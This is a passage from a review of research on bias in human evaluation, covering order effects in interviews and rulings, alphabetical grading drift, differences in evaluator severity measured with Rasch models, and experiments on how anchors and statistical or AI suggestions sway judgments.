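The previous section gave reasons to doubt that interviewers are simply learning how good the pool is, and another test adds to that doubt. If interviewers were learning, they should react more to clear evidence than to unclear evidence, and a candidate on whom the other two evaluators agree is presumably easier to read. But Radbruch and Schiprowski found that such candidates influenced the next rating no more than candidates on whom the evaluators disagreed.

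Two of their results count against the simplest form of the gambler's fallacy, in which an interviewer who has just said yes expects the next answer to be no. First, the previous candidate's quality mattered even when the vote was the same, so candidates who followed an outstanding yes did worse than those who followed a narrow one. Second, two yeses in a row lowered the next candidate's chances no more than one did. The first result could still fit a more elaborate version, in which interviewers expect a strong candidate to be followed by a weaker one and vice versa.

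The evidence from the firm's separate scores for analytical skill and for leadership and teamwork is mixed. A previous candidate's analytical strength lowered the next candidate's analytical score almost three times as much as strength in leadership and teamwork did, a difference that chance would rarely produce. For the leadership and teamwork score, the corresponding gap was smaller, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.24, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in four if there were no real difference).

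### The business-school interviews

Simonsohn and Gino tested whether an interviewer's average score so far that day predicts the next score, using 9,323 interviews conducted by 31 interviewers between 2000 and 2009. Interviewers saw about 4.5 applicants a day and scored them from 1 to 5. The analysis started with the third interview of the day, because narrow bracketing should matter most once an interviewer has already given several scores.

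For each point the day's average rose, the next applicant's score fell by about 0.1 points. This effect is larger than it looks because the scores don't vary much. After a run of applicants one standard deviation better than usual, the next one lost about 0.075 points. To make up for that, an applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard business-school admission test, or 23 more months of work experience. Of the 18 interviewers with enough interviews to analyse separately, 17 showed a negative effect, though it was statistically significant for only eight.

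The school did not assign applicants at random, so the authors checked whether strong applicants tended to precede weak ones. Earlier scores that day did not predict a lower GMAT score or less work experience for the next applicant. When the authors shuffled each interviewer's records a hundred times, the effect disappeared. However, they had no independent standard for judging the earlier applicants, only the same interviewer's scores, so they could not distinguish a day of strong applicants from a day of generous marking.

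Simonsohn and Gino tested for contrast effects using the five sub-scores that interviewers gave for communication, drive, teamwork, accomplishment and interest in the school. If an eloquent applicant makes the next one seem less articulate, that second applicant should get a lower communication score. An interviewer worried about giving too many top marks, however, has little reason to keep track of communication scores. None of the five sub-scores showed a significant effect, so the researchers concluded that contrast was an unlikely explanation. One of their reviewers objected that specific scores may leave less room for bias than an overall impression does.

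The estimate for the sub-scores is also imprecise. When the authors averaged the five sub-scores, the estimated effect was −0.051 with a p-value of 0.22, which implies a margin of error of about 0.08 in either direction. The true effect could be zero, or larger than the −0.088 they found for the overall score with all their controls in place. The firm's interviewers, by contrast, did show an effect on sub-scores.

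The influence of the day's average grew as the day went on, which fits narrow bracketing better than contrast. An average of 4, where 2.8 is normal, is a surplus of 2.4 points after two applicants and 7.2 points after six, so someone keeping a tally should react to it more strongly late in the day. Simonsohn and Gino concede that contrast could also grow over a day, so the pattern does not rule it out.

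The two sets of findings are compatible, because a tally could also explain why the group as a whole had a weaker influence in the study grant data. Simonsohn and Gino tested only the daily average, so their results don't show whether the last applicant mattered more than the others.

The origin of the business-school data is another reason to place less confidence in that estimate than in those from the study grant and the firm, even though nothing in Simonsohn's entry on Many Co-Authors (2023) points to tampering. According to the entry, Gino forwarded the files from the school's admissions office in ten email attachments, which Simonsohn still has. All but one of the files had the same creation and last-edit time, which left no room for changes, and the other was last edited 14 minutes after it was created. Simonsohn also searched online for applicants named in the files and confirmed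 that many had attended the school. The former employee who provided the data did not reply to a message. Simonsohn wrote that it would have been "difficult, but far from impossible" to manufacture the effect, and planned a closer look later that autumn. The data are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Decisions in selection interviews can rarely be checked against a right answer. Chen and colleagues studied three kinds of work outside hiring and admissions, and in two of them they knew which decisions were mistakes.

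Their largest set of consequential decisions comes from US immigration courts, where 357 judges decided 150,357 asylum cases between 1985 and 2013. The courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order of filing. Across all cases, judges were only half a percentage point less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a refusal. They emphasise a larger figure, 3.3 points, which is based on about 24,000 decisions. It excludes judges who grant asylum to almost everyone or almost no one, and counts only consecutive cases on the same day that reached the court by the same route. Excluding extreme judges is reasonable, since a judge who refuses everyone cannot alternate. But the larger figure does not describe a typical decision, and no one can say which individual rulings were wrong.

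The loan officers took part in an experiment in India by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in which they judged real past applications in sets of six, in random order. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Officers who earned the same fee for every loan they approved, good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. Officers whose pay depended on how the loans had turned out showed almost no such effect overall, although those with middling approval rates still showed some. Each set contained four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who had worked out the design would have been right to alternate. But officers paid for accuracy, who had the most to gain from spotting this, alternated least.

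Baseball gives the cleanest measure of error because cameras record where each pitch went. When the batter does not swing, the umpire must call a strike if the ball passed through a defined zone and a ball if it did not. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike right after calling one. The gap was 3.5 points for pitches within an inch and a half of the edge of the zone, and about 0.2 for obvious ones. By analogy, order would affect borderline candidates most in hiring.

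The table sets these estimates, most of them from Chen and colleagues, beside those of Radbruch and Schiprowski.

| Setting | Decisions analysed | Change in the chance of a yes after a yes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting interviews | 5,165 | −13 |
| Study-grant interviews | 26,970 | −6 |
| Loan files, officers paid the same for every approval | 7,640 (all pay schemes together) | −8 |
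| Asylum cases, all judges | 150,357 | −0.5 |
| Asylum cases, narrowest sample | 23,990 | −3.3 |
| Umpires, consecutive pitches | 898,741 | −1.5 |
| Umpires, pitches near the edge | 151,501 | −3.5 |

Order effects stand out in interviews, perhaps because an interviewer has more discretion than an umpire and knows less about each case than a judge who has heard several hours of argument. Vives and others reported in 2021 that candidates in another high-stakes hiring process were less likely to pass after evaluators had been generous to earlier ones. But Radbruch and Schiprowski cite work by Jin and others (2023) in which physicians tended to repeat their previous decision.

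The order effect was weaker among more experienced asylum judges and loan officers, but not among more experienced interviewers. The more experienced judges showed about a third of the effect that less experienced ones did, and among loan officers, age and more time spent on a file also went with a weaker effect. One possible reason interviewers did not improve is that an evaluator for the study grant typically returns only every year or two, while an asylum judge decides many hundreds of cases. That explanation works less well for the firm, whose consultants interview throughout the year.

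The studies also point to different mechanisms. Among asylum judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no difference once Chen and colleagues took account of the previous decision, which is the reverse of what happened in the interviews. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured quality too poorly to detect contrast. For asylum cases, they predicted quality from facts such as nationality, which leave out most of what a judge hears. Judges and umpires reacted most strongly after two yeses in a row, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. Loan officers, however, seemed to react less to their last decision than to the one before it, which neither the gambler's fallacy nor contrast would predict, though the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

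### Alphabetical order in online grading

The order effects described so far come from a candidate's neighbours. Scores can also drift as an evaluator works through a long pile of files, whoever comes before or after. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) looked for this drift in the records of a large US university in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*. Staff there mark assignments in Canvas, software that lists students by surname unless the marker changes the setting. When staff followed that list, they marked students whose surnames began with A eighth on average and those whose surnames began with Z fortieth.

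After excluding records such as very fast marking and pass/fail assignments, the researchers had about 10 million human-marked submissions. A marker's fiftieth to sixtieth submissions got scores about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. The decline also appeared when the marking order had almost nothing to do with surnames, so differences between students with names early and late in the alphabet don't explain it. It remained after the researchers removed the last tenth of submissions to arrive, which might have been weaker work.

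The best evidence that order causes the surname gap comes from markers who graded in reverse alphabetical order. They made up about 5 percent of markers, according to UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), the university's own account of the research. With these markers, students at the start of the alphabet did worse instead. When marking was in alphabetical order, students with surnames from A to E gained about 0.3 points out of 100 compared with random order, and those at the end of the alphabet lost about as much. Pei and colleagues give a much larger loss of 0.15 standard deviations in their text, but their chart shows about 0.02. The chart is more plausible, since 0.3 points is 0.02 standard deviations if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

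Students whose work was marked later also complained more and asked for more re-marking, even at the same score, and the researchers concluded from this that the quality of marking falls. This evidence is weaker because they defined a submission's place in the queue by the last time anyone changed its grade. If a student complained and the marker then changed the grade, the submission would move to the end of the queue, so complaints would be more common among late submissions even if markers never tired. The researchers suspect that fatigue is the cause, but they did not measure it directly.

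Earlier studies of marking, including Bhargava (2008) and Goldbach and others (2022), found no significant link between order and score. Pei and colleagues attribute these null results to small samples from few kinds of courses. The 2022 study may also have found no link because it looked only at exams from the fiftieth position onward, and much of the decline in the Canvas data happens before then.

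The surname effect is much smaller than the effect of the previous interviewee, but it doesn't average out. A candidate who follows a strong candidate in one interview may follow a weak one in the next, whereas a student called Young is near the end of the list in every course. The same applies to the faculty hiring committees that read applications alphabetically, if their scores drift as the markers' did. Marking assignments differs from judging job applications, however, in that a marker usually has an answer key or a rubric. The surname gap was clearest in the humanities and social sciences, where marking leaves more to judgment.

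### From the size of the bias to a cure

None of the evaluators in these records saw a predicted score or a report on their own past strictness. The records can therefore show how much bias an aid would have to remove, but not how much would remain. They do not measure the weight of advice, which is how far evaluators move their judgments toward the advice they receive, and the remaining bias cannot be estimated without it.

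The apparent remedies mostly have the same limitation. Interviews after an hour's break show less contrast, but no one assigned breaks at random, and adding an hour's break to a crowded day might work differently from a lunch break that everyone expects. Loan officers who spent longer on a file alternated less, but perhaps careful officers both read slowly and resist the bias, in which case making a hasty colleague slow down would achieve little. The exception is pay, which the experimenters assigned at random. Evaluators can reduce the effect when they have a reason to be accurate, at least compared with people who earn the same for a bad loan as for a good one. Few admissions offices could pay by results, since they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done.

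Researchers can use records to test a remedy if an organisation introduces it for only some evaluators or from a known date, and keeps recording decisions in the same way. The study grant programme introduced its warning about contrast from a known date.

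## Lenient and strict evaluators, and what they know about their own standards

Following a strong interviewee puts a candidate at a disadvantage, and so does drawing a strict interviewer, whatever the order of the interviews. In the study-grant interviews that Radbruch and Schiprowski analysed, the two disadvantages were about the same size. To measure an evaluator's severity, however, an institution has to know how other evaluators would have rated the same candidates, and most evaluators see different candidates.

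### Why raw averages mislead

The obvious way to measure leniency is by each evaluator's average score or pass rate. Medical examiners call strict colleagues "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, describe a 1974 paper that identified a hawk in the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. "Examiner X" had seen 367 candidates, of whom 46.3 percent passed, compared with 66.0 percent of the other candidates. X had worked with ten different partners, so one harsh partner can't explain the gap. But the comparison assumes that candidates reached examiners more or less at random, so that X's were not simply weaker. An examiner who often gets the hardest part of an exam will also look like a hawk.

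Random assignment removes such systematic differences, but chance differences remain. Seaward, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Rating the Rater*, studied applications for specialist training in plastic surgery at a Texas medical school, where 18 readers each scored 36 or 37 files from 1 to 5. A typical reader's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8. With so few files, the average scores of two equally strict readers could easily differ by a quarter of a point.

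The simplest solution is for every evaluator to read every application. In one of the studies in *Dedicated Poster Abstracts*, two faculty members and two residents each read the same 103 applications to a residency program. The faculty members gave an average score of 7.6 out of 10 and the residents 6.6, a gap that differences between applicants can't explain because all four read the same files. At half an hour per file, though, each evaluator spent about 50 hours reading.

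### Estimating severity from shared candidates

Two evaluators' strictness can be compared even if they share only some applicants. Suppose evaluators A and B each accept or reject 120 applicants, with 60 applicants in common. A accepts 46 percent overall and B accepts 58 percent, so A looks stricter. Their decisions on the 60 shared applicants are as follows.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
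| A accepts | 25 | 15 |
| A rejects | 5 | 15 |

A accepted 40 of these applicants and B accepted 30, so A is more lenient. A's overall acceptance rate is lower because A's other 60 applicants were weaker.

The *Rasch model* expresses this comparison as a number. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds of a yes equals the candidate's ability minus the evaluator's severity. The unit is the *logit*, where 0 logits means an even chance and 1.1 logits means odds of three to one. If A and B judge independently and disagree about an applicant, the odds that A is the one who said yes depend only on the gap in severity, because the applicant's ability cancels out. Here those odds are 15 to 5, so B is stricter by log(15/5), or 1.1 logits. An applicant with an even chance in front of B would have a three-in-four chance in front of A. The estimate rests on only the 20 applicants on whom A and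 B disagree, not the 40 on whom they agree, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.1 logits.

Comparisons can also be indirect. If evaluator C shares applicants with B and is 0.5 logits more lenient than B, then A is 0.6 logits more lenient than C, even if A and C have no applicant in common. McManus and colleagues compare this to ranking tennis or chess players by who has beaten whom.

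Real evaluations usually involve several tasks and more than two possible scores. The *many-facet Rasch model*, set out in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, a simulation study of clinical exams, adds a term for each:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − task difficulty − severity − step_k

P_k is the chance that the evaluator gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the chance of the score just below it. The step term measures how hard it is to get from one score to the next, since evaluators may give a 4 readily but save the 5 for exceptional candidates. A computer program estimates all the terms together, so that evaluators don't appear strict just because they saw weak candidates or scored hard tasks.

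McManus and colleagues applied the model to 142,030 marks from nine sittings of the Royal Colleges' current clinical exam, which tests each candidate at a series of *stations*, or separate tasks. Two examiners watch every encounter and independently mark it as Clear Fail, Fail, Pass or Clear Pass. They estimated the step from Fail to Pass at 0 logits and the standard deviation of examiner severity at 0.33 logits. If a candidate with an ability of 0.5 logits at an average station will get either a Fail or a Pass, the chance of a Pass is 62 percent with an average examiner, 54 percent with one a standard deviation stricter, and 70 percent with one a standard deviation more lenient.

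The method can put evaluators on the same scale only if shared candidates link them all, directly or through a chain of colleagues. When McManus and colleagues tried using only two consecutive sittings, the examiners fell into 19 unconnected groups. The director of the Texas program read all 222 files, which links every reader to every other. Even so, Seaward and colleagues judged the Rasch model a poor fit for their data because each reader gave each applicant only one overall score.

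Severity estimates also need a lot of data. In the Royal Colleges' exam, the standard error was 0.19 logits for an examiner who had seen 50 candidates, which is more than half the standard deviation between examiners. It fell to 0.07 after 400 candidates. The estimate for a reviewer who reads a few dozen files a year would therefore be very uncertain. Some evaluators' ratings provide almost no information. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model*, a study of how one hospital chose its chief residents, five of the 55 raters gave all six candidates the top mark on every question they answered.

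The model also assumes that an evaluator is equally strict with everyone and on every task, which is only roughly true. Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, modelled examiners in a clinical exam as differing both in how high they scored overall and in how far apart they scored good and poor performances. Overall severity accounted for 34 percent of the variation in scores, and the differences in spread for another 7 percent. A single severity number would not show that an examiner is harsh only on weak candidates.

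### How large the differences are

The Texas program had told its readers to average 2.5 and use the whole scale, yet their averages and spreads differed widely. Scores for the same applicant had a median variance of 0.68, so two readers of one file were often a point apart. Seaward and colleagues adjusted the scores for each reader's average and spread, which changed whether 16 applicants got an interview in a year with 45 invitations. Severity alone probably does not account for all 16 changes, because the adjustment also evened out the spread of readers' scores and treated every batch of files as equally strong.

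Many medical schools now use *multiple mini-interviews*, in which applicants have a series of short interviews, each with a different interviewer. Castro, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Utilising Random Effects Models to Analyse Multiple Mini-Interviews for Prospective Medical Students*, analysed the scores that 83 interviewers gave 352 applicants at Lancaster University in England. Differences between applicants accounted for 22.9 percent of the variance in single-interview scores, and differences in interviewers' severity accounted for 10.8 percent. Roberts, Rothnie and colleagues (2010), in *Should candidate scores be adjusted for interviewer stringency or leniency*, had found similar shares with 207 interviewers, 19.1 and 8.9 percent. In that study, interviewers' extra strictness on particular questions accounted for another 5.1 percent.

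These shares vary with the task. Griffin and Wilson (2010), in *Interviewer bias in medical student selection*, measured them at each of the nine stations of an Australian medical school's mini-interviews over two years, and found that interviewers accounted for 3.1 to 24.8 percent. Some of this appears to be disagreement about what a good answer is. At four stations, the average fell from 20.2 to 7.0 percent in the second year, after interviewers had practised scoring with those stations' actual material. At the other five, it was about 12 percent in both years. The school did not choose the four stations at random, so this is only suggestive.

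In the Royal Colleges' exam, examiners accounted for 12 percent of the systematic variance and candidates for 87 percent, but systematic variance leaves out the unexplained part. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022) included that part in its analysis of the 18-station exam that foreign doctors take to work in Britain's health service. Examiners accounted for 15.9 percent of the variance in station scores, more than candidates did. The highest figure comes from a communication-skills exam that Harasym and others studied in 2008, where examiners accounted for 44 percent and students for 10.3 percent, according to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*.

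Because the studies divide up the variance differently, the fairest comparison is the ratio between the evaluators' share and the candidates' share.

| Setting | Evaluators (% of variance) | Candidates (% of variance) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication-skills exam (Harasym and others) | 44 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| Exam for foreign doctors, station scores (Homer) | 15.9 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| Same exam, overall grade for each station (Homer) | 7.9 | 9.5 | 0.8 |
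| Mini-interviews (Roberts and colleagues) | 8.9 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Mini-interviews, Lancaster (Castro and colleagues) | 10.8 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| Royal Colleges' clinical exam (McManus and colleagues) | 12 (systematic only) | 87 (systematic only) | 0.1 |

A high ratio can mean that evaluators differ a lot or that candidates differ little, and the second is common in selection because earlier rounds have already removed the weakest applicants. Training does not eliminate the differences between evaluators. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) uses data from a German test for foreign applicants to universities, whose raters are experienced teachers who are systematically trained and regularly monitored. The gap between the strictest and most lenient of the 29 raters of written work was still about a third as wide as the gap between the best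 and worst examinees.

These shares describe a single score, but a candidate's result usually combines several. At Lancaster, averaging nine interviews cuts the interviewers' contribution from 10.8 to about 1.2, while the applicants' contribution stays at 22.9. With three interviewers, their contribution would be 3.6. Differences in severity therefore distort results most when only two or three people score each file.

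Differences in examiner severity affect results even with ten examiners per candidate. McManus and colleagues estimated that adjusting for severity and station difficulty would have changed the result for about 4 percent of candidates, moving 2.6 percent from fail to pass and 1.5 percent from pass to fail. Roberts and colleagues calculated that a similar adjustment would significantly change the ranking of 11.5 percent of medical school applicants. The change in Homer's analysis was much larger, with the pass rate rising from 87.2 percent to 97.1 percent, but it does not isolate severity. The analysis removed every estimated source of error, which also lowered the pass mark because the mark is derived from the examiners' scores. Homer treats the comparison as hypothetical.

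### Do evaluators know where they stand?

Evaluators normally don't find out how colleagues would have scored the same candidates, so a reviewer who has rejected most of a pile can reasonably conclude that the pile was weak.

The few studies that compare evaluators' beliefs with their scores come from medical exams, and they suggest that examiners are poor judges of their own severity. *"On the same page"?* (Sturman, Ostini and colleagues, 2017) cites one study in which examiners' ratings of their own severity correlated at only 0.11 with their measured severity, and another in which strict examiners did not know they were strict.

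Sturman and colleagues also asked family doctors who examined students at an Australian university to rate themselves on a scale from 1 (very lenient) to 10 (very stringent). All the answers fell between 3 and 7. Yet on one type of case, eight of the eleven examiners had average marks that differed from the overall average by more than three standard errors. Some of that difference may reflect the students and cases each examiner got, because the researchers could not fully separate those effects from the examiner's severity.

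Their correlations are harder to interpret. Before the examiners received any feedback, their self-ratings correlated with their average marks at 0.29 for one type of case and 0.67 for the other, which the researchers describe as weak or modest accuracy. But on the scale they describe, examiners who know they are strict should give lower marks, so accurate self-knowledge would produce a negative correlation. Taken literally, the positive correlations mean that examiners who thought themselves strict tended to give higher marks. The researchers may have reversed the scale in their analysis. With about ten examiners in each comparison, the correlations would be unreliable either way.

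One examiner had worried about being too lenient and felt reassured after seeing how colleagues had marked. Another, who was relatively strict, found that the figures matched their view of themselves and saw no reason to change.

None of the studies of residency files and mini-interviews described above asked evaluators to estimate their own severity. The nearest evidence from real selection comes from *Rater Perceptions of Bias Using the Multiple Mini-interview Format*, in which Alweis, Fitzpatrick and Donato (2015) interviewed 13 people who had selected doctors for a US hospital's residency program. Five worried that they judged applicants against others seen the same day. One of them said that a strong first applicant raises the bar for the rest of the day, sometimes without the interviewer noticing until about the third interview. These interviewers could describe the bias, but Alweis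 and colleagues did not compare their accounts with their scores, so the study doesn't show whether awareness helped.

### Feeling generous and worrying about looking soft

Evaluators who don't know how they compare with colleagues may still notice that they have just been generous by their own standards. If they then compensate, the next candidate's score will be too low. For example, an interviewer might give an 8 to someone who deserved a 7, feel uneasy, and give a 5 to the next person, who deserved a 6. The interviewer's average would be exactly right, so an estimate of their severity would not reveal a problem, but both candidates would have the wrong score.

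The records of real interviews are consistent with this. Simonsohn and Gino's business-school interviewers gave lower scores after a generous start to the day. But the records don't show whether interviewers felt they had been generous, and other order effects would produce much the same pattern. A direct test would ask evaluators how generous their last score had been and check whether the answer predicts the next score, after accounting for the previous candidate's quality. Compensation would also make severity harder to correct afterwards. McManus and colleagues would rather examiners keep their habits, because a bias can be adjusted for only if it is steady.

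Evaluators might score harshly to impress a committee, or leniently to seem kind. In "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile had people read positive and negative book reviews, and they judged the negative reviewers to be more intelligent and competent but less likeable. However, the experiment measured what readers thought of the reviewers, so it doesn't show that evaluators change their scores to influence such opinions.

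Griffin and Wilson studied interviewers in real medical school selection. In 2007, the school's interviewer training emphasised the dangers of leniency, and interviewers who scored high on neuroticism, the personality trait associated with anxiety, gave lower marks (a correlation of −0.25). In 2006, without that emphasis, the correlation was −0.08. Griffin and Wilson suggest that the more neurotic interviewers overcorrected in 2007 because they worried about doing the job properly. This is a guess made after the fact, and with roughly 150 interviewers in one year and 90 in the other, chance alone could produce the difference between the two correlations. Personality had only a small effect overall. The most consistent finding was that more agreeable interviewers gave higher marks, and even that explained less than 7 percent of the variance.

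There is also pressure in the opposite direction. Sturman and colleagues note that examiners are sometimes reluctant to fail students whom they privately judge to be below standard, and one of their participants found failing students easier after seeing colleagues do it. It is unclear whether this carries over to admissions, because people who read files never have to face the applicants they reject. To find out, an institution could tell a random half of its evaluators that the committee will see their names next to their scores. None of the studies of severity in selection described here tried this.

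### When a strict evaluator may be right

The Rasch model measures each evaluator's strictness relative to the group's average, so an evaluator it rates as strict may be the only one applying the intended standard. McManus and colleagues mention a more sympathetic description of "hawks" and "doves", in which doves are "candidate centred" and want to pass as many people as possible, while hawks are "patient centred" and want to protect the public from poor doctors. Experienced examiners in their data were slightly stricter. This could mean that experience teaches people what the standard should be, but it could equally mean that strict people volunteer more often.

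If the institution has defined its standard, an evaluator who departs from it is making an error. At Lancaster, the middle score in each category means the level expected of a student entering medical school, so an interviewer who demands more for that score is misusing the scale. If the institution hasn't defined a standard, strictness may reflect a defensible view about whether it is worse to admit someone who will struggle or to turn away someone who would have done well. Later performance can show how often each mistake happens, at least among those admitted, but not how much each one matters.

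Evaluators may also value different things. The faculty members in the poster study agreed closely with each other, as did the residents (a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but agreement between the two groups was much lower, at 0.58. A difference in strictness alone would shift everyone's score by the same amount, but the lower reliability may mean that the groups also ranked the applicants differently. Treating such disagreement as only a difference in strictness would discard anything that just one group noticed.

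A defensible standard can still be unfair if it applies only to the applicants who happen to get a particular evaluator. This matters most where places are limited. If a program will interview exactly 45 people, one evaluator's high standard moves that evaluator's applicants down the list and lets others take their places, but it doesn't raise the quality of the group as a whole.

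## Laboratory experiments with outside numbers and statistical predictions

Even if an institution knows how strict its evaluators are, it still has to find out what happens when they see an outside number or a statistical prediction. Experimenters can test this directly because they can randomly choose who sees the number and use cases whose outcomes they already know, which admissions offices and employers can rarely do.

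### Using an anchor on purpose

A formula that combines test scores usually predicts at least as well as a person who sees the same scores, yet most employers prefer their own judgment. Shu's (2018) University of Minnesota dissertation, *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, tested a compromise based on the idea that, if people can't help moving toward a number they have just considered, showing them an accurate one might improve their judgment.

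Shu recruited 1,400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 1,234. Each participant saw 40 real employees' scores on five personality traits and predicted, from 0 to 100, how likely each employee was to avoid behaviour that harms the employer. Shu told everyone that three of the traits predict this best, above all conscientiousness. A control group of 189 worked unaided. The other 1,045 first saw a prediction for each employee from a crude formula that counted all five traits equally. They said whether that prediction was too high, too low or about right, and then gave their own.

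People who saw the number made slightly better predictions. Their scores correlated with the employees' actual behaviour at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.38 for the control group. The best-fitting formula reached only 0.45, so there was little room to improve. People who saw the number also became more consistent, as a measure of how closely each person's scores followed a single fixed rule rose from 0.89 to 0.94.

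The gain came even though the number partly undid the effect of Shu's instructions. Aided participants gave conscientiousness a relative weight of 0.30, compared with 0.46 in the control group, and gave more weight to two traits that predict little. They probably still did better because they applied their rules more consistently and fewer of them used a very bad rule.

The model in the theory section gives a rough estimate of how far people moved toward the aid. A final score's distance from the aid's number should be 1 − w times what it would have been without the aid, where w is the weight of advice. Control participants' scores were on average 17.5 points from the number they would have seen, and aided participants' scores were 10.1 points away, which implies a w of about 0.42.

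The aid's gain of 0.03 is small enough that some of it could come from how Shu excluded participants. Shu dropped 144 people whose scores contradicted their own verdicts, for example those who called a number too high and then gave a higher one. Control participants gave no verdicts, so this check could remove careless people only from the aided groups.

### Precision, source and the limits of following

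Shu also varied the number's precision and its supposed source. Some participants saw a precise figure such as 92.2 and others a rounded one such as 90. Participants' scores stayed slightly closer to the precise figures, but the correlation between scores and anchors did not change.

People were told that the numbers came from a formula, an expert, or a statistical model of an expert's judgments, but the numbers were the same in every case. The source made no difference to how closely people followed them, although Shu had expected people to follow the expert most, given how much employers distrust formulas. Asked afterwards, people who thought the numbers came from a formula said they had relied on them more than did people who thought they came from an expert. So an institution can't find out how much influence an aid has by asking its evaluators.

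When the figures were precise, people who attributed them to an expert predicted slightly less accurately than those who attributed them to a formula. Shu tested many such combinations, and this one barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the difference may be due to chance.

How closely people stayed to the number hardly predicted how well they did. Of the 1,045 aided participants, 669 predicted better than the number itself, and those who departed further from it tended to beat it by more (a correlation of 0.38). Among the other 376, those who departed further tended to fall further short of it (−0.43). Shu concludes that departing from an aid is sensible for people who have a better rule and harmful for people who don't.

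However, those two correlations are partly a result of arithmetic. Anyone who copies the number matches its accuracy exactly, so only people who depart from it can do much better or much worse. Sorting people afterwards by whether they beat the number would produce this pattern even if the difference were due to luck. The more useful result is that most people could improve on a mediocre aid when they knew something it didn't take into account, in this case which traits mattered.

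### Weakening the pull of a number

An institution would want evaluators to resist a bad number. One approach is to have them consider the opposite, which weakened anchoring in Chapman and Johnson's work. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested the idea with car experts and found that listing arguments against a suggested price reduced its influence on their valuations.

Warnings seem weaker. George, Duffy and Ahuja (2000), in *Countering the anchoring and adjustment bias with decision support systems*, added warnings to software that helped people estimate the value of a house, but the anchoring effect persisted. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, found that accountability, or expecting to answer for one's judgments, also did not reduce anchoring in doctors' estimates of risk.

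The doctors' risk estimates differed greatly between the high and low anchors, but their treatment choices were the same, perhaps because both estimates were high enough to call for the same treatment. Similarly, a biased score harms a candidate only if the bias moves it across a cut-off, so an experiment that measures only scores can exaggerate how much an anchor affects who gets in.

More time is another possible remedy, and the insufficient-adjustment account of anchoring predicts that it should help. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI model's suggestion on the screen and between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct suggestion to see whether people would notice. Workers rejected these false suggestions 48 percent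 of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. This 19-point difference is a rough estimate because each person saw only two such cases at each time limit, and the margin of error around it extends almost to zero.

A larger experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. The model now lacked three useful facts that the participants could see, and some groups got the longer time only when the model was unsure. People working alone were right 61.9 percent of the time, and the model was right 60 percent of the time. The four groups that saw its suggestions were right between 61.0 and 61.9 percent of the time.

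The suggestions made a large difference in individual cases, even though the totals barely changed. When the model was unsure and wrong, people working alone were right 62 percent of the time, while people who saw its suggestion were right only 36 to 44 percent of the time. Extra time alone hardly helped in these cases (37.5 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for a group with a fixed, shorter time). Among people who saw suggestions, the group that got extra time and was also told when the model was unsure did best, at 43.8 percent. Rastogi and colleagues had no group that was told this without getting extra time, so the information alone might have been enough.

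### Is following a suggestion a bias?

The economist Jason Collins doubts that these participants were biased at all. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), he points out that Rastogi and colleagues told them the model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that bore this out, so they had good reason to follow the model if they believed that figure.

Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a person who is right 62 percent of the time disagrees with a suggestion that is right 85 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the suggestion is right in 78 percent of the disagreements, so the person should defer to it. At the model's real accuracy of 60 percent, the suggestion is right in only 48 percent of them, so deferring to it lowers accuracy very slightly. That would explain why the totals barely moved.

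Collins also notes that whatever made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions made them less likely to follow right ones too. Similarly, listing reasons against a number, or taking longer over it, makes people give less weight to good numbers as well as bad ones. An institution should therefore work out whether its aid is better than its evaluators before trying to reduce the aid's influence on them.

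The aid is often more accurate than people are, and they adjust their judgments too little towards it. Collins cites a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Collins also reanalysed data from Dietvorst and others (2018), who let some people change ten of a statistical model's forecasts. The changes made the forecasts worse.

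### Numbers from other reviewers, and one's own first number

Evaluators can also anchor on each other's scores. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* (2019) describes an experiment in which Harvard researchers asked 277 academics at seven US medical schools to assess funding applications. After scoring a proposal, each academic saw ratings that supposedly came from experts in the field. The researchers had invented these ratings and randomly set them above or below the academic's own score.

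Of these academics, 47.1 percent changed their score, all but one of them toward the invented ratings. Nobody in a control group that could revise without seeing any ratings changed their score. Most changes were a single point, which can still decide whether a proposal gets funded.

Like Rastogi and colleagues' participants, these academics had a reason to change their scores, because experts' opinions are evidence. More worryingly, women were 13.9 percent more likely than men to change their score, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24 percent less often than others. If a panel shares its scores before settling them, the members who change theirs most readily lose influence over the result, whether or not their judgment was worse. Panels may behave differently in practice, since a randomised trial at the machine-learning conference ICML found no evidence that reviewers herd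 in discussion.

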